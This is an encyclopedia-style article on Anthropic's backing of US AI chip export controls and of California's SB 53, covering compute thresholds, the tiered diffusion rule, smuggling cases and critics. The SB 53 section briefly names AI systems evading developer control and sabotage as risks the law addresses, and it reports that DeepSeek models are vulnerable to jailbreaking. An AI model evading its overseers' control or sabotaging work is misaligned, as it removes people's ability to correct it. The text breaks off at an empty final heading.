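# Anthropic's support for chip export controls and compute-based AI rules

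## What chip controls and compute thresholds measure

Anthropic is an American artificial intelligence (AI) developer best known for its Claude models. In 2025 it publicly urged the US government to keep and tighten limits on exports of advanced AI chips. It also backed SB 53, a California law that applies to AI developers based on their revenue and the computing power used to train their models. Critics said such rules burden US firms and allied countries and protect Anthropic from rivals. They accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a regulated firm or industry shapes regulation for its own benefit at the public's expense.

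Both sets of rules measure compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. Specialised chips supply most of it. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as a multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100, which analysts in 2025 used as a benchmark, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, places OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in a generation of models trained with about 10^25 FLOP.

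Training adjusts a model's weights, the numerical parameters inside it, so that the model predicts its data better. Developers expect more compute to yield more capable models because of a regularity known as scaling laws. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a filing to the US Commerce Department, draws on a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which says that a model's performance depends on its size, the amount of training data and the compute used in training. As all three grow together, the model's prediction error falls along a fairly smooth curve, so a developer can estimate how well a larger run will do before paying for it. Each further step down the curve requires multiplying the compute, so the amount used in training has grown very fast. Anthropic cites an estimate that training compute for notable AI systems has doubled roughly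 every six months since 2010, a 350-million-fold increase in 13 years. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes a dip in confidence in late 2024 and early 2025, when companies reportedly saw poorer returns and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 disappointed many people. Progress has since sped up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) uses figures published by OpenAI to calculate that the prediction error of the company's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

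### Why regulators count compute

Chips are much easier to track than model weights. A chip is a physical object with a maker, a seller and a buyer, and a leading model needs thousands of chips for months. A thief can copy weights and send them anywhere instantly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, based its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on this difference. BIS also pointed out that developers set a compute budget at the start of training. An official can therefore ask for the number before the model exists to be tested. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a paper in favour of international limits, likewise lists objectivity and early intervention among the advantages of compute thresholds.

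Compute is an input, however, and regulators care about the capabilities and risks of the resulting models. The research group Epoch AI considers training compute a useful proxy for capability because it correlates with benchmark scores. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) argues that training compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect proxy for risk, and that regulators should not base high-stakes decisions directly on it. A more limited use, which *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also discusses, is as an initial filter for models that deserve a closer look.

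Even as a filter, a training-compute threshold can miss capable models. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was short of time and put its effort into the later stages of training on a smaller model. A developer can also spend more compute on inference, which means running the finished model. In a hypothetical example from *Beyond Training* (2026), repeated sampling and longer reasoning let a model trained on 10^24 FLOP do what would otherwise take 10^26. The thresholds that the paper reviews would miss this gain because they count only training compute.

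Training methods also become more efficient, so a fixed number of FLOP produces a stronger model every year. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed using prediction error itself to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a staff member of the evaluation group METR who thinks this is much better than using compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency. Compute still has the advantage that a regulator can learn the budget in advance, whereas it can measure prediction error only once the model exists.

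### Limits on buyers and thresholds for developers

Chip controls restrict who may buy computing hardware. They bind both the seller and the buyer, and apply before anyone has trained a model. Compute thresholds determine which developers have duties such as reporting or risk assessment, without restricting purchases.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained on more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and it adds obligations for the provider. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53, anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP is a "frontier developer." A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

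A fixed compute threshold covers more models as training budgets grow. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) counted about two dozen models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, and its median forecast for the end of 2028 was 165 above that threshold and 81 above 10^26. Enforcers of chip controls can use licences and shipping records, whereas enforcing a compute threshold depends largely on the developer's own count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that none of the threshold regimes it examined had an independent technical means of verifying reported training compute.

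### How the diffusion rule was to work

The chip control Anthropic commented on was the BIS framework of January 2025, usually called the diffusion rule. US controls since October 2022 had aimed mainly at China and other countries of concern, but Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls. BIS responded by requiring a licence to export the most advanced chips to any country, with some exceptions. The exceptions sorted countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers.

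Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Companies headquartered there could obtain chips for use in those countries without a licence. They had to certify, among other things, that they would not rent out enough computing power for an outsider to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Tier 3 was China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and the other countries under a US arms embargo, together with Macau. BIS kept its existing strict controls on these countries. Tier 2 was all the remaining countries, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen.

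BIS set the Tier 2 limits in "total processing performance" (TPP), which adds up the rated performance of all the chips. CSIS converted the main figures into equivalent numbers of H100 chips.

| Route into Tier 2 | Who shares the limit | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception | One buyer, per calendar year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences | All licensed buyers in one country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
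| National authorisation | One company in one country, by the end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National authorisation | The same, during 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

Shipments under the small-order exception required notice to BIS but no licence. According to a White House fact sheet (2025), the ceiling applied to orders, and these purchases would not count against the country caps. In the rule itself, the ceiling is a yearly total for each buyer across all sellers. A buyer could not have avoided it by splitting a large order, though separate companies would each have had their own allowance.

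Larger purchases needed a licence. BIS would presumptively approve applications until the country reached its cap, and then refuse them. If a government gave the US government suitable security assurances, its country's cap could be doubled to about 100,000 H100s.

Trusted data-centre operators had two further routes, both outside the country cap. A company headquartered outside Tier 3 could apply for the national authorisation in the table. BIS set that authorisation's quarterly limits about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it expected the most advanced models to need. Operators from Tier 1 could instead apply for a universal authorisation, a single approval to build data centres in any country outside Tier 3. This limited the share of a company's AI computing power in each place instead of the number of chips, with at most 25% outside Tier 1 and at most 7% in any one Tier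 2 country. A US company also had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States.

The rule covered the weights of closed models, whose developers do not publish them, as well as hardware. Exporting the weights of a closed model trained on more than 10^26 operations would have required a licence, which BIS would have refused by default for destinations outside Tier 1. Companies based in Tier 1 had an exception for their own sites in Tier 2 if they met security conditions. Published weights were exempt, as were closed models weaker than the best published one, and customers abroad could still use any model over the internet. BIS chose 10^26 because weights from smaller runs were already stored around the world, and because government experts expected the next generation of models to make dangerous misuse considerably easier. It called compute a "reasonable proxy" for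 performance and committed to considering better measures as they appeared.

### From a chip order to a training run

Time connects a number of chips to a total of FLOP:

training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

The calculation uses a speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per H100, which is very close to the 989 trillion implied by the CSIS figures. It uses 40% utilisation because chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

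- 50,000 H100s then perform 2 × 10^19 FLOP per second. They reach 10^26 in 5 million seconds, or 58 days.
- 1,700 H100s perform 6.8 × 10^17 FLOP per second. They need about 147 million seconds, or 4.7 years.

The calculation assumes one uninterrupted run on a single well-connected cluster, using 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so using them would roughly halve both times.

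On these assumptions, one operator that gathered a Tier 2 country's whole allowance in one place could have passed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 FLOP in two months and reached about 6 × 10^26 in a year. The cap did limit how far a country could keep up with developers elsewhere, who according to BIS planned far larger clusters by the end of the decade. The allowance shrinks only in comparison with what unrestricted buyers can add. CSIS calls it shrinking and converts the 50,000 H100s into about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, but the limit is on performance, so those 13,000 chips do the same work.

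The small-order exception was tighter, but it renewed every year. A buyer who bought the full 1,700 chips each January and used them all to train one model would pass 10^26 operations after about two and a half years. Hardly any developer would do this, since newer chips and methods would overtake the model long before it was finished. The exception was more useful to a single buyer for running models, or for training ones well behind the frontier.

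### Dates

- **March 2025:** Anthropic called for tighter chip export controls in a submission to the US government.
- **29 April 2025:** Anthropic filed its comment on the diffusion rule. It published a summary the next day, *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025).
- **May 2025:** The Trump administration withdrew the rule. It had already signalled a repeal by 8 May, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported. BIS then announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and told its officials not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.
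- **September 2025:** Anthropic endorsed SB 53.
- **1 January 2026:** SB 53 came into force.

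## Anthropic's 2025 submissions on chip exports

On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) responded to a White House request for ideas on a national AI Action Plan. Its ten-page response covered government testing of powerful models, security at AI labs, energy supply, federal use of AI and the technology's economic effects. Anthropic also called for tighter export controls on chips and some model weights, with four specific requests.

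One recommendation was to control the H20, a chip that Nvidia had made for sale to China and that US export rules did not yet cover. Anthropic acknowledged that the H20 is worse than the H100 at initial training. But it is very good at generating text, and reinforcement learning requires a lot of generated text, since a model makes many attempts at a task and training reinforces the better ones.

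Anthropic also wanted the United States to require countries at high risk of chip smuggling to sign agreements before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 US chips. Each country would have to align its export controls with American ones, act against smuggling to China and stop its companies from working with the Chinese military. The diffusion rule gave countries a larger chip allowance if they offered such assurances, whereas Anthropic would have made the assurances compulsory for high-risk hosts.

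Anthropic also asked BIS to lower Tier 2's small-order exception of 1,700 H100s, which it valued at about $40 million. About 29 orders just under that limit add up to 50,000 chips, a Tier 2 country's whole allowance under ordinary licences. Because each buyer had its own yearly limit, a smuggler would have needed about 29 front companies to buy that many within a year. Anthropic did not propose a new figure and left the choice to the End-User Review Committee, a panel of federal agencies. Finally, it asked for more money for BIS to enforce the rules.

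### What the April comment added

By the time Anthropic commented on the diffusion rule on 29 April, the administration had restricted the H20, and Anthropic praised the decision. It repeated its other requests almost word for word and again gave no new figure for small orders.

The main addition was a plea not to pause the rule. Anthropic argued that the administration should make any changes with the rule in force and the 15 May compliance date intact, because Chinese companies would use any delay to stockpile chips. It cited the H20 as a precedent. Chinese companies had received about a million of these chips in 2024, worth $12 billion, and ordered another 1.3 million for $16 billion before the restriction.

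Anthropic also proposed letting countries with secure data centres and reliable export controls move up a tier and obtain more chips. It added remote access to the list of things high-risk countries would have to guard against. A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still rent one in another country's data centre, and US export law did not prevent this in April 2025.

Analysts who favoured controls agreed with much of this. *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025), a comment from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also warned that even a short pause could set off stockpiling and smuggling, and also called for safeguards against training through the cloud. Unlike Anthropic, it urged the government to keep small orders easy, so that applications around the world would run on US technology.

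### Evidence that controls slow China

Anthropic's case depends on the claim that a chip shortage is holding Chinese developers back. Its main statistical evidence was an Epoch AI analysis, which found that the compute used for Chinese models grew fast enough between 2019 and 2021 to catch up with American models. Since late 2021, Chinese compute has grown about threefold a year, compared with fivefold at US labs. At those rates, the ratio of US to Chinese compute grows by two-thirds every year and more than quadruples in three years.

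The slowdown began in late 2021, before the US introduced broad controls on advanced AI chips in October 2022, so something else probably started it. The controls may have prolonged it. Anthropic wrote only that they had "seemingly" slowed Chinese labs, and it noted that Epoch AI calls at least one of its own estimates for individual models speculative.

Anthropic also quoted Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who named the embargo on high-end chips as the company's main constraint. Liang said that Chinese companies needed twice the computing power to get the same results, and up to four times as much when their less efficient use of data was included. These multiples describe how efficiently the companies use compute. Better methods could reduce them without more chips, but until then they make any shortage worse. Liang's remark about the embargo is stronger evidence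 that export controls have an effect, since he has direct knowledge and no obvious reason to make US policy look effective.

Both sides of the debate over export controls cited DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025. Anthropic pointed out that DeepSeek had built a cluster of 10,000 Nvidia A100s before controls applied to them. Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, a post for the cloud company Oracle, instead concluded that a developer with weaker chips can make up the difference by using more of them.

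That works only if China can make or buy enough of the weaker chips. Anthropic reported that the share of usable chips from production of Huawei's Ascend 910B had stayed at 20% between 2020 and 2025, and that the newer 910C did half as much computing per watt as Nvidia's GB200. The difference per watt matters less because China has electricity to spare. *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), Anthropic's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that December, put China's net additions to generating capacity in 2024 at more than ten times the American figure. The testimony's chip estimates are stronger evidence. It estimated that the best US-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that makers of the US-designed chips probably produced a hundred times as many.

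### The smuggling cases

In its April comment, Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed graphics chips alongside live lobsters. The news story it cites for the baby bump is about a woman carrying more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are ordinary PC chips.

Anthropic also described a "major" operation that sent 53,000 banned chips to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. The chips were worth $12 million, or about $226 each. Anthropic's estimate of $40 million for 1,700 H100s puts the price of one H100 at about $23,500, roughly a hundred times as much. More than two-thirds of the period fell before October 2022. The chips were almost certainly not advanced AI chips, so the case is weak evidence of how much AI computing power reached China.

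An Nvidia spokesperson responded in early May that American firms should focus on innovation rather than tell "tall tales" about bulky, delicate electronics being smuggled in baby bumps or with lobsters. The objection is fair for the baby bump case but weaker against another case in the comment, in which Singaporean prosecutors alleged a $390 million fraud involving servers. According to Anthropic, the servers held Nvidia chips and went to DeepSeek. That sum would buy at most about 16,600 H100s at the same price, nearly ten times the small-order exception.

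Stronger evidence has appeared since. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, reports that US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China. It also cites US government and media reports that DeepSeek trained its latest model on banned American chips. The Supermicro charges are still unproven, but the quantity alleged would matter to a leading developer. Nvidia's position has changed too. PBS News (2026), in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, reported that Huang told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believes smugglers move computers containing Nvidia chips.

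### What the controls would have cost

The H20 control had the clearest financial cost for Nvidia, which stood to lose the $16 billion of orders that Anthropic cited as stockpiling. Fortune (2025) put China's share of Nvidia's revenue at 17%.

The cost of the diffusion rule, which would have reduced sales to Tier 2, is harder to estimate. Nvidia predicted in January 2025 that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without improving security, but gave no figures. Glueck (2025) wrote in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the rule would shrink the global chip market for US firms by 80%, but the post came out before BIS published the final text and shows no calculation. The figure could be right only if the United States and the allies with largely free access made up no more than a fifth of the market.

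Oracle's complaints about paperwork were more specific. To use the universal authorisation, an operator had to meet FedRAMP High, a US security standard for sensitive government data, at every data centre the authorisation covered. The standard requires a location under US jurisdiction, so according to Glueck no data centre abroad complied. Glueck also calculated that an operator using its full 7% allowance in each country would reach its 25% limit for Tier 2 after three and a half countries. For the same reason, Brookings expected operators to concentrate on three large markets. But each operator could have picked different countries, and buyers elsewhere could still have obtained chips through small orders and ordinary licences.

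Both critics thought countries short of American chips would turn to Chinese suppliers, though CSIS considered this unlikely in the short term because Huawei was at least one or two generations behind Nvidia. Brookings named Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates as countries able to invest in alternatives. CSIS agreed that Poland and the Baltic states would bitterly resent their place in Tier 2. The law firm Steptoe reports that the tiers aggravated Poland and Israel.

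Anthropic's comment partly answers the concern about lost sales by arguing that demand for advanced chips would exceed supply for years, and that companies could not build data centres fast enough both in the United States and abroad. If so, Nvidia could have sold most of the chips withheld from Tier 2 to other buyers, which would also have suited Anthropic as a large user of compute. The rule would then have shifted sales between countries at first, and reduced them only once supply caught up. This argument does not address the allies' grievance, but Anthropic's proposal to let countries change tiers would have eased it for those that qualified. CNAS acknowledged that the rule's complexity had caused substantial concern among partners, and recommended promoting American AI abroad alongside any restrictions.

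### Withdrawal of the rule and sales to China

The administration sided with the exporters and withdrew the rule in May 2025. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the withdrawal came amid protests from industry and US partners and allies.

When the White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, Anthropic welcomed most of it but objected that the administration had just lifted its restriction on H20 exports. Anthropic's technical argument had shifted towards memory. Newer models rely more on inference, and a chip's memory bandwidth, the speed at which it can read its memory, limits how much inference it can do. Anthropic wrote that Huawei's chips exceeded the H20 in raw computing power, but that no Chinese-made chip matched its memory bandwidth. It also rejected the idea that sales would keep China dependent on American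 chips, arguing that the Chinese government would pursue self-reliance anyway.

In the December testimony, Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, praised the administration for refusing to export Blackwell chips, Nvidia's leading generation at the time. Chhabra also urged it to hold back H200-class chips because their performance is close to Blackwell's. But in January 2026 the government reopened a route for H200 sales to China through new licensing, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

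### The May 2026 paper and its critics

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic called the controls "incredibly successful" but acknowledged that the best US models were perhaps only several months ahead of Chinese ones. It attributed the small gap to smuggling, chips rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic argued that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed these routes. This reasoning is hard to test because it treats a Chinese lag as proof that the controls work and a Chinese success as proof that they leak.

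Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, criticized seven of the paper's assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, beginning with the date. He noted that Anthropic's chief executive had earlier spoken of transformative AI arriving in 2026 or 2027, and that the company now said 2028. However, the two 2025 submissions gave an earliest date, "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", whereas 2028 is when Anthropic expects such systems to exist. Faster progress in 2026 has also made short timelines easier to defend.

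Ding's argument about adoption does not depend on how fast models improve. Anthropic expects a military to field a new AI capability within weeks. Ding replies that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change economies and armies, because organisations had to rearrange their work around them. China also adopts such technologies more slowly than the United States. Its businesses, for example, use cloud computing at half the American rate.

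Controls gain time now, but they may also push China to build its own advanced chip industry and supply chains that future controls cannot reach. ChinAI argues that if AI's main effects on national power are a decade away, that drawback grows and the benefit shrinks. Ding adds that tighter chip controls would make it harder to cooperate with China on AI safety, which Anthropic says it also wants to do.

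Anthropic answers that China's drive for its own chips began years before the controls and has not closed the gap. It cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The forecast supports a claim about the next two years but is weaker evidence about Ding's longer period, because Huawei's output can grow steadily while falling relative to Nvidia's.

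### The remote-access rule

Renting chips abroad was lawful because BIS's export regulations did not cover computing power supplied through the cloud. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, dates that decision to 2009 and says BIS confirmed it in 2014. Anthropic's May 2026 paper cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese companies Alibaba and ByteDance were training their flagship models in Southeast Asia on chips they could not have imported.

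Anthropic raised the problem again in its Senate testimony, and Congress took it up soon afterwards. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026 (Wise, 2026). The bill would let the government control cloud access as it controls exports. Oracle opposed it. Glueck (2026) wrote in *How we win* that passing it would be an excellent start if Congress wanted second place in AI.

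BIS acted first, with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a large amount of computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres already doing so have 90 days to obtain a licence. BIS will judge applications case by case, and the rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts.

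Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million TPP, which is about 760 H100s and less than half the old small-order exception. At 40% utilisation, that many chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese developer could therefore rent enough chips for research or a modest service without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a leading model.

The rule may also produce better evidence on whether controls slow China's AI development. The Business Times (2026) reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to chips abroad.

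The government has addressed remote access more directly than Anthropic's other concerns, with a rule that came nearly 19 months after the April comment. Anthropic was one of several influences on the rule. BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, and Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal around Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive earlier that month and has since returned.

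To curb smuggling, BIS chose to require licences rather than the agreements Anthropic had proposed. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is a US-based company and the exporter reports the sale. The same rule formally abolished the diffusion rule, including its tiers and the 1,700-chip exception. Anthropic had wanted a lower limit on small orders, but a Polish or Swiss company buying for its own use now has no limit. Anthropic was still asking for larger enforcement budgets in May 2026.

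BIS also removed the diffusion rule's control on model weights, although Anthropic had asked for restrictions on some weights. The American Action Forum notes that by then the administration had used other means to restrict foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models.

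## Anthropic's endorsement of California's SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it. The law requires developers of the largest models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk, and the state can fine the larger developers for breaking their own safety rules.

### Two levels of duty

As enacted, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) addresses "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

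Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, giving the release date, supported languages, intended uses and similar facts. It must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovery. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. It may not retaliate against employees who manage these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the law.

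Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects unreleased weights. Their transparency reports must summarise the risk assessments for each model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state a confidential summary of any risk assessments for models they use internally.

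Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which reach $1 million per violation and apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that fails to report an incident therefore faces no fine under SB 53, although an employee it punishes for whistleblowing can sue it.

Here is how the law would treat three invented developers:

- **Developer A** trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and had $3 billion in revenue last year. It is a large frontier developer and has all the duties above. The maximum fine for one violation is about 0.03% of its revenue.
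- **Developer B** used the same compute but had $50 million in revenue. It has only the basic duties. If a large technology company controlled it, the parent's revenue would count too, and B would have the full set.
- **Developer C** used 5 × 10^25 FLOP and had $100 billion in revenue. It has no duties under the law, because revenue matters only once a developer has passed the compute threshold.

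Developer C could come under the law without starting a new model. The compute count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so C would pass the threshold if it used slightly more than another 5 × 10^25 FLOP to improve its existing model.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

State senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. According to a comparison of the two bills by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk. If a model caused harm, the fine could have reached 10% of the cost of its training compute, or 30% for repeat offences, so the maximum for any covered model would have been at least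 $10 million. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and appointed a group of experts to recommend an alternative.

The group reported in June 2025 and favoured an approach it called "trust but verify". In July, Wiener used its recommendations to turn SB 53 into a transparency bill for the largest AI companies. Legislators then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped the independent audits that would have begun in 2030. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

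Late amendments also limited whistleblower protection to fewer people, a change Winshell criticised in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). Contractors, including outside testers and auditors, lost it. Among employees, only those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents have the new protection. Others can still use California's general whistleblower law to report a violation of SB 53, but an engineer on another team who reports a danger that breaks no law has less protection.

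The last of these amendments came on 5 September. Anthropic announced its support three days later, so it endorsed the narrower version.

### Anthropic's reasons and reservations

In its endorsement, Anthropic (2025) wrote that SB 53 would legally require practices that it and other leading developers already followed. It argued that without a law, competition could lead companies to cut back on safety work and disclosure as their models became more powerful. Anthropic wanted "a level playing field where disclosure is mandatory, not optional". It also approved of exempting start-ups and smaller companies. It would have preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one.

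Anthropic preferred disclosure to the technical mandates in SB 1047. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains why in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls having mixed feelings about the bill because legislators were writing rules before anyone knew what form the risks would take. Anthropic had run into the same problem with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei warns that under a fixed list of requirements, the ones that matter little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort.

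SB 53 puts competing developers on equal terms only in disclosure. Each developer writes its own framework, so a rival can promise less than Anthropic does and still comply. It must publish any material change to that framework, with a justification, within 30 days, so it cannot quietly drop a promise.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document that may go further than the law. SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its compliance framework, but the state would find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply.

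Anthropic also had reservations about the bill. It called the 10^26 FLOP threshold "an acceptable starting point" but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules, though the Legislature had just reduced their power to do so. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General change the law's definitions by regulation, but the final version only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes to the Legislature.

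Anthropic had proposed a federal transparency law in July 2025, also limited to established developers of the most capable models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares the proposal with eight other schemes, including SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and counts it among the two with the lightest touch. CSIS was surprised that Anthropic's proposal was the only scheme without security measures, such as protection for model weights. SB 53 is stricter on that point.

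### Compliance costs and differing state laws

Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. In a joint letter that the Assembly committee reproduced, they called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also thought quarterly summaries were unnecessary and feared that hackers or foreign adversaries could obtain them. They cited "significant costs", but neither the letter nor the committee's analysis estimates them.

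The enacted text limits these costs. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details, and the documentation they already publish with new models can serve as the transparency report. The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount depends on how severe the violation is. For a company like Anthropic, the added expense is probably mostly legal review and reporting. A company that has just passed both thresholds and has never written a safety framework would have more to do. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

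The trade groups had a better argument against the revenue test, which came from Newsom's own expert working group. The group had advised against general thresholds based on a developer's size, warning that they could miss small companies with influential models, such as DeepSeek, and catch large companies in other industries that were only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids catching those large companies, because a bank or carmaker has no duties unless it trains a frontier model. But it can still miss small companies, since one with a dangerous model has at most the basic duties.

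Another objection is that companies will have to follow different rules in every state. The Trump administration has made this argument and, according to CSIS, issued an order in December 2025 that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws too. New York's final version has the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's, but developers must report incidents within 72 hours instead of 15 days. Illinois requires outside evaluation. A developer could meet most of these requirements with one set of documents written to the strictest standard, so the laws do add a burden, but a much smaller one than three unrelated laws would.

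Anthropic agrees that a federal law would be better, as long as it is strong enough. In early June 2026, two House members released a draft bill that would override state AI laws for three years (FGS Global, 2026). Less than a week later, Anthropic urged Congress not to block state rules unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026).

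### Dangerous models below the threshold

When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he wrote that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones it targeted, so a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected to applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. SB 53, which he signed a year later, addresses the second objection by imposing lighter duties, but it has the same compute threshold as SB 1047. The Legislature acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may require further legislation.

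DeepSeek's latest models, for example, fell below 10^26 FLOP, as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in October. Yet in US government tests, they were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These weaknesses suggest that a model's training compute is a poor guide to how well its developer has secured it, though they do not prove that the models could cause a catastrophe.

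Supporters can reply that the threshold is only a first filter. But the duties are so light that extending them to smaller models would add little burden, which weakens the case for setting the threshold as high as 10^26 operations.

Public estimates suggest that few models exceed SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI listed only three: OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and two versions of xAI's Grok. About 15 more were between 10^25 and 10^26. CSIS infers that SB 53 would in practice apply to just two developers.

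Two companies is probably too low a count. None of the three models is Anthropic's, yet Anthropic has published a compliance framework and describes itself as a developer that the law covers. All three models date from 2025, and leading companies often keep their training compute secret, so outsiders may be missing newer models. The law also applies as soon as a developer starts a large enough training run, long before anyone outside could estimate its size. Brookings's estimate of "only a handful" of companies fits the evidence better.

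The Department of Technology must review the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Developers can estimate their training compute in advance, but outsiders have trouble verifying it. The department may recommend a test based on capabilities instead, but the Legislature would have to pass any change.

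### The law's first year

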